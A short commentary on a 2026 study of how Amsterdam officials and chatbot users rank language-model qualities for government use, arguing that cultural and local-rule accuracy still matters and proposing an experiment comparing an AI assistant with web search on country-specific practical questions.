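People who choose AI systems for public services don't seem to rank cultural knowledge highly. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts at the City of Amsterdam rated ten qualities of a language model for government use, and knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data came last. Among 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and factual accuracy came first by a wide margin.

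This is some evidence that cultural gaps matter less in office work than benchmark scores suggest. When a civil servant asks a model to simplify a letter, the letter already contains the local facts. But both groups valued accuracy, which includes getting Dutch rules right, and a resident who asks a public chatbot about a permit needs correct information about those rules. The categories overlap too much for the ratings to show that cultural errors are harmless.

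Researchers could test for this harm directly by giving Danes practical questions whose answers are specific to Denmark, such as how much notice a tenant must give. One group would use an AI assistant and the other an ordinary web search. The researchers would record who got a wrong answer and who noticed, then check some months later who had acted on it. Repeating the test with Americans and American rules would show how much of the harm comes from living in a small country.
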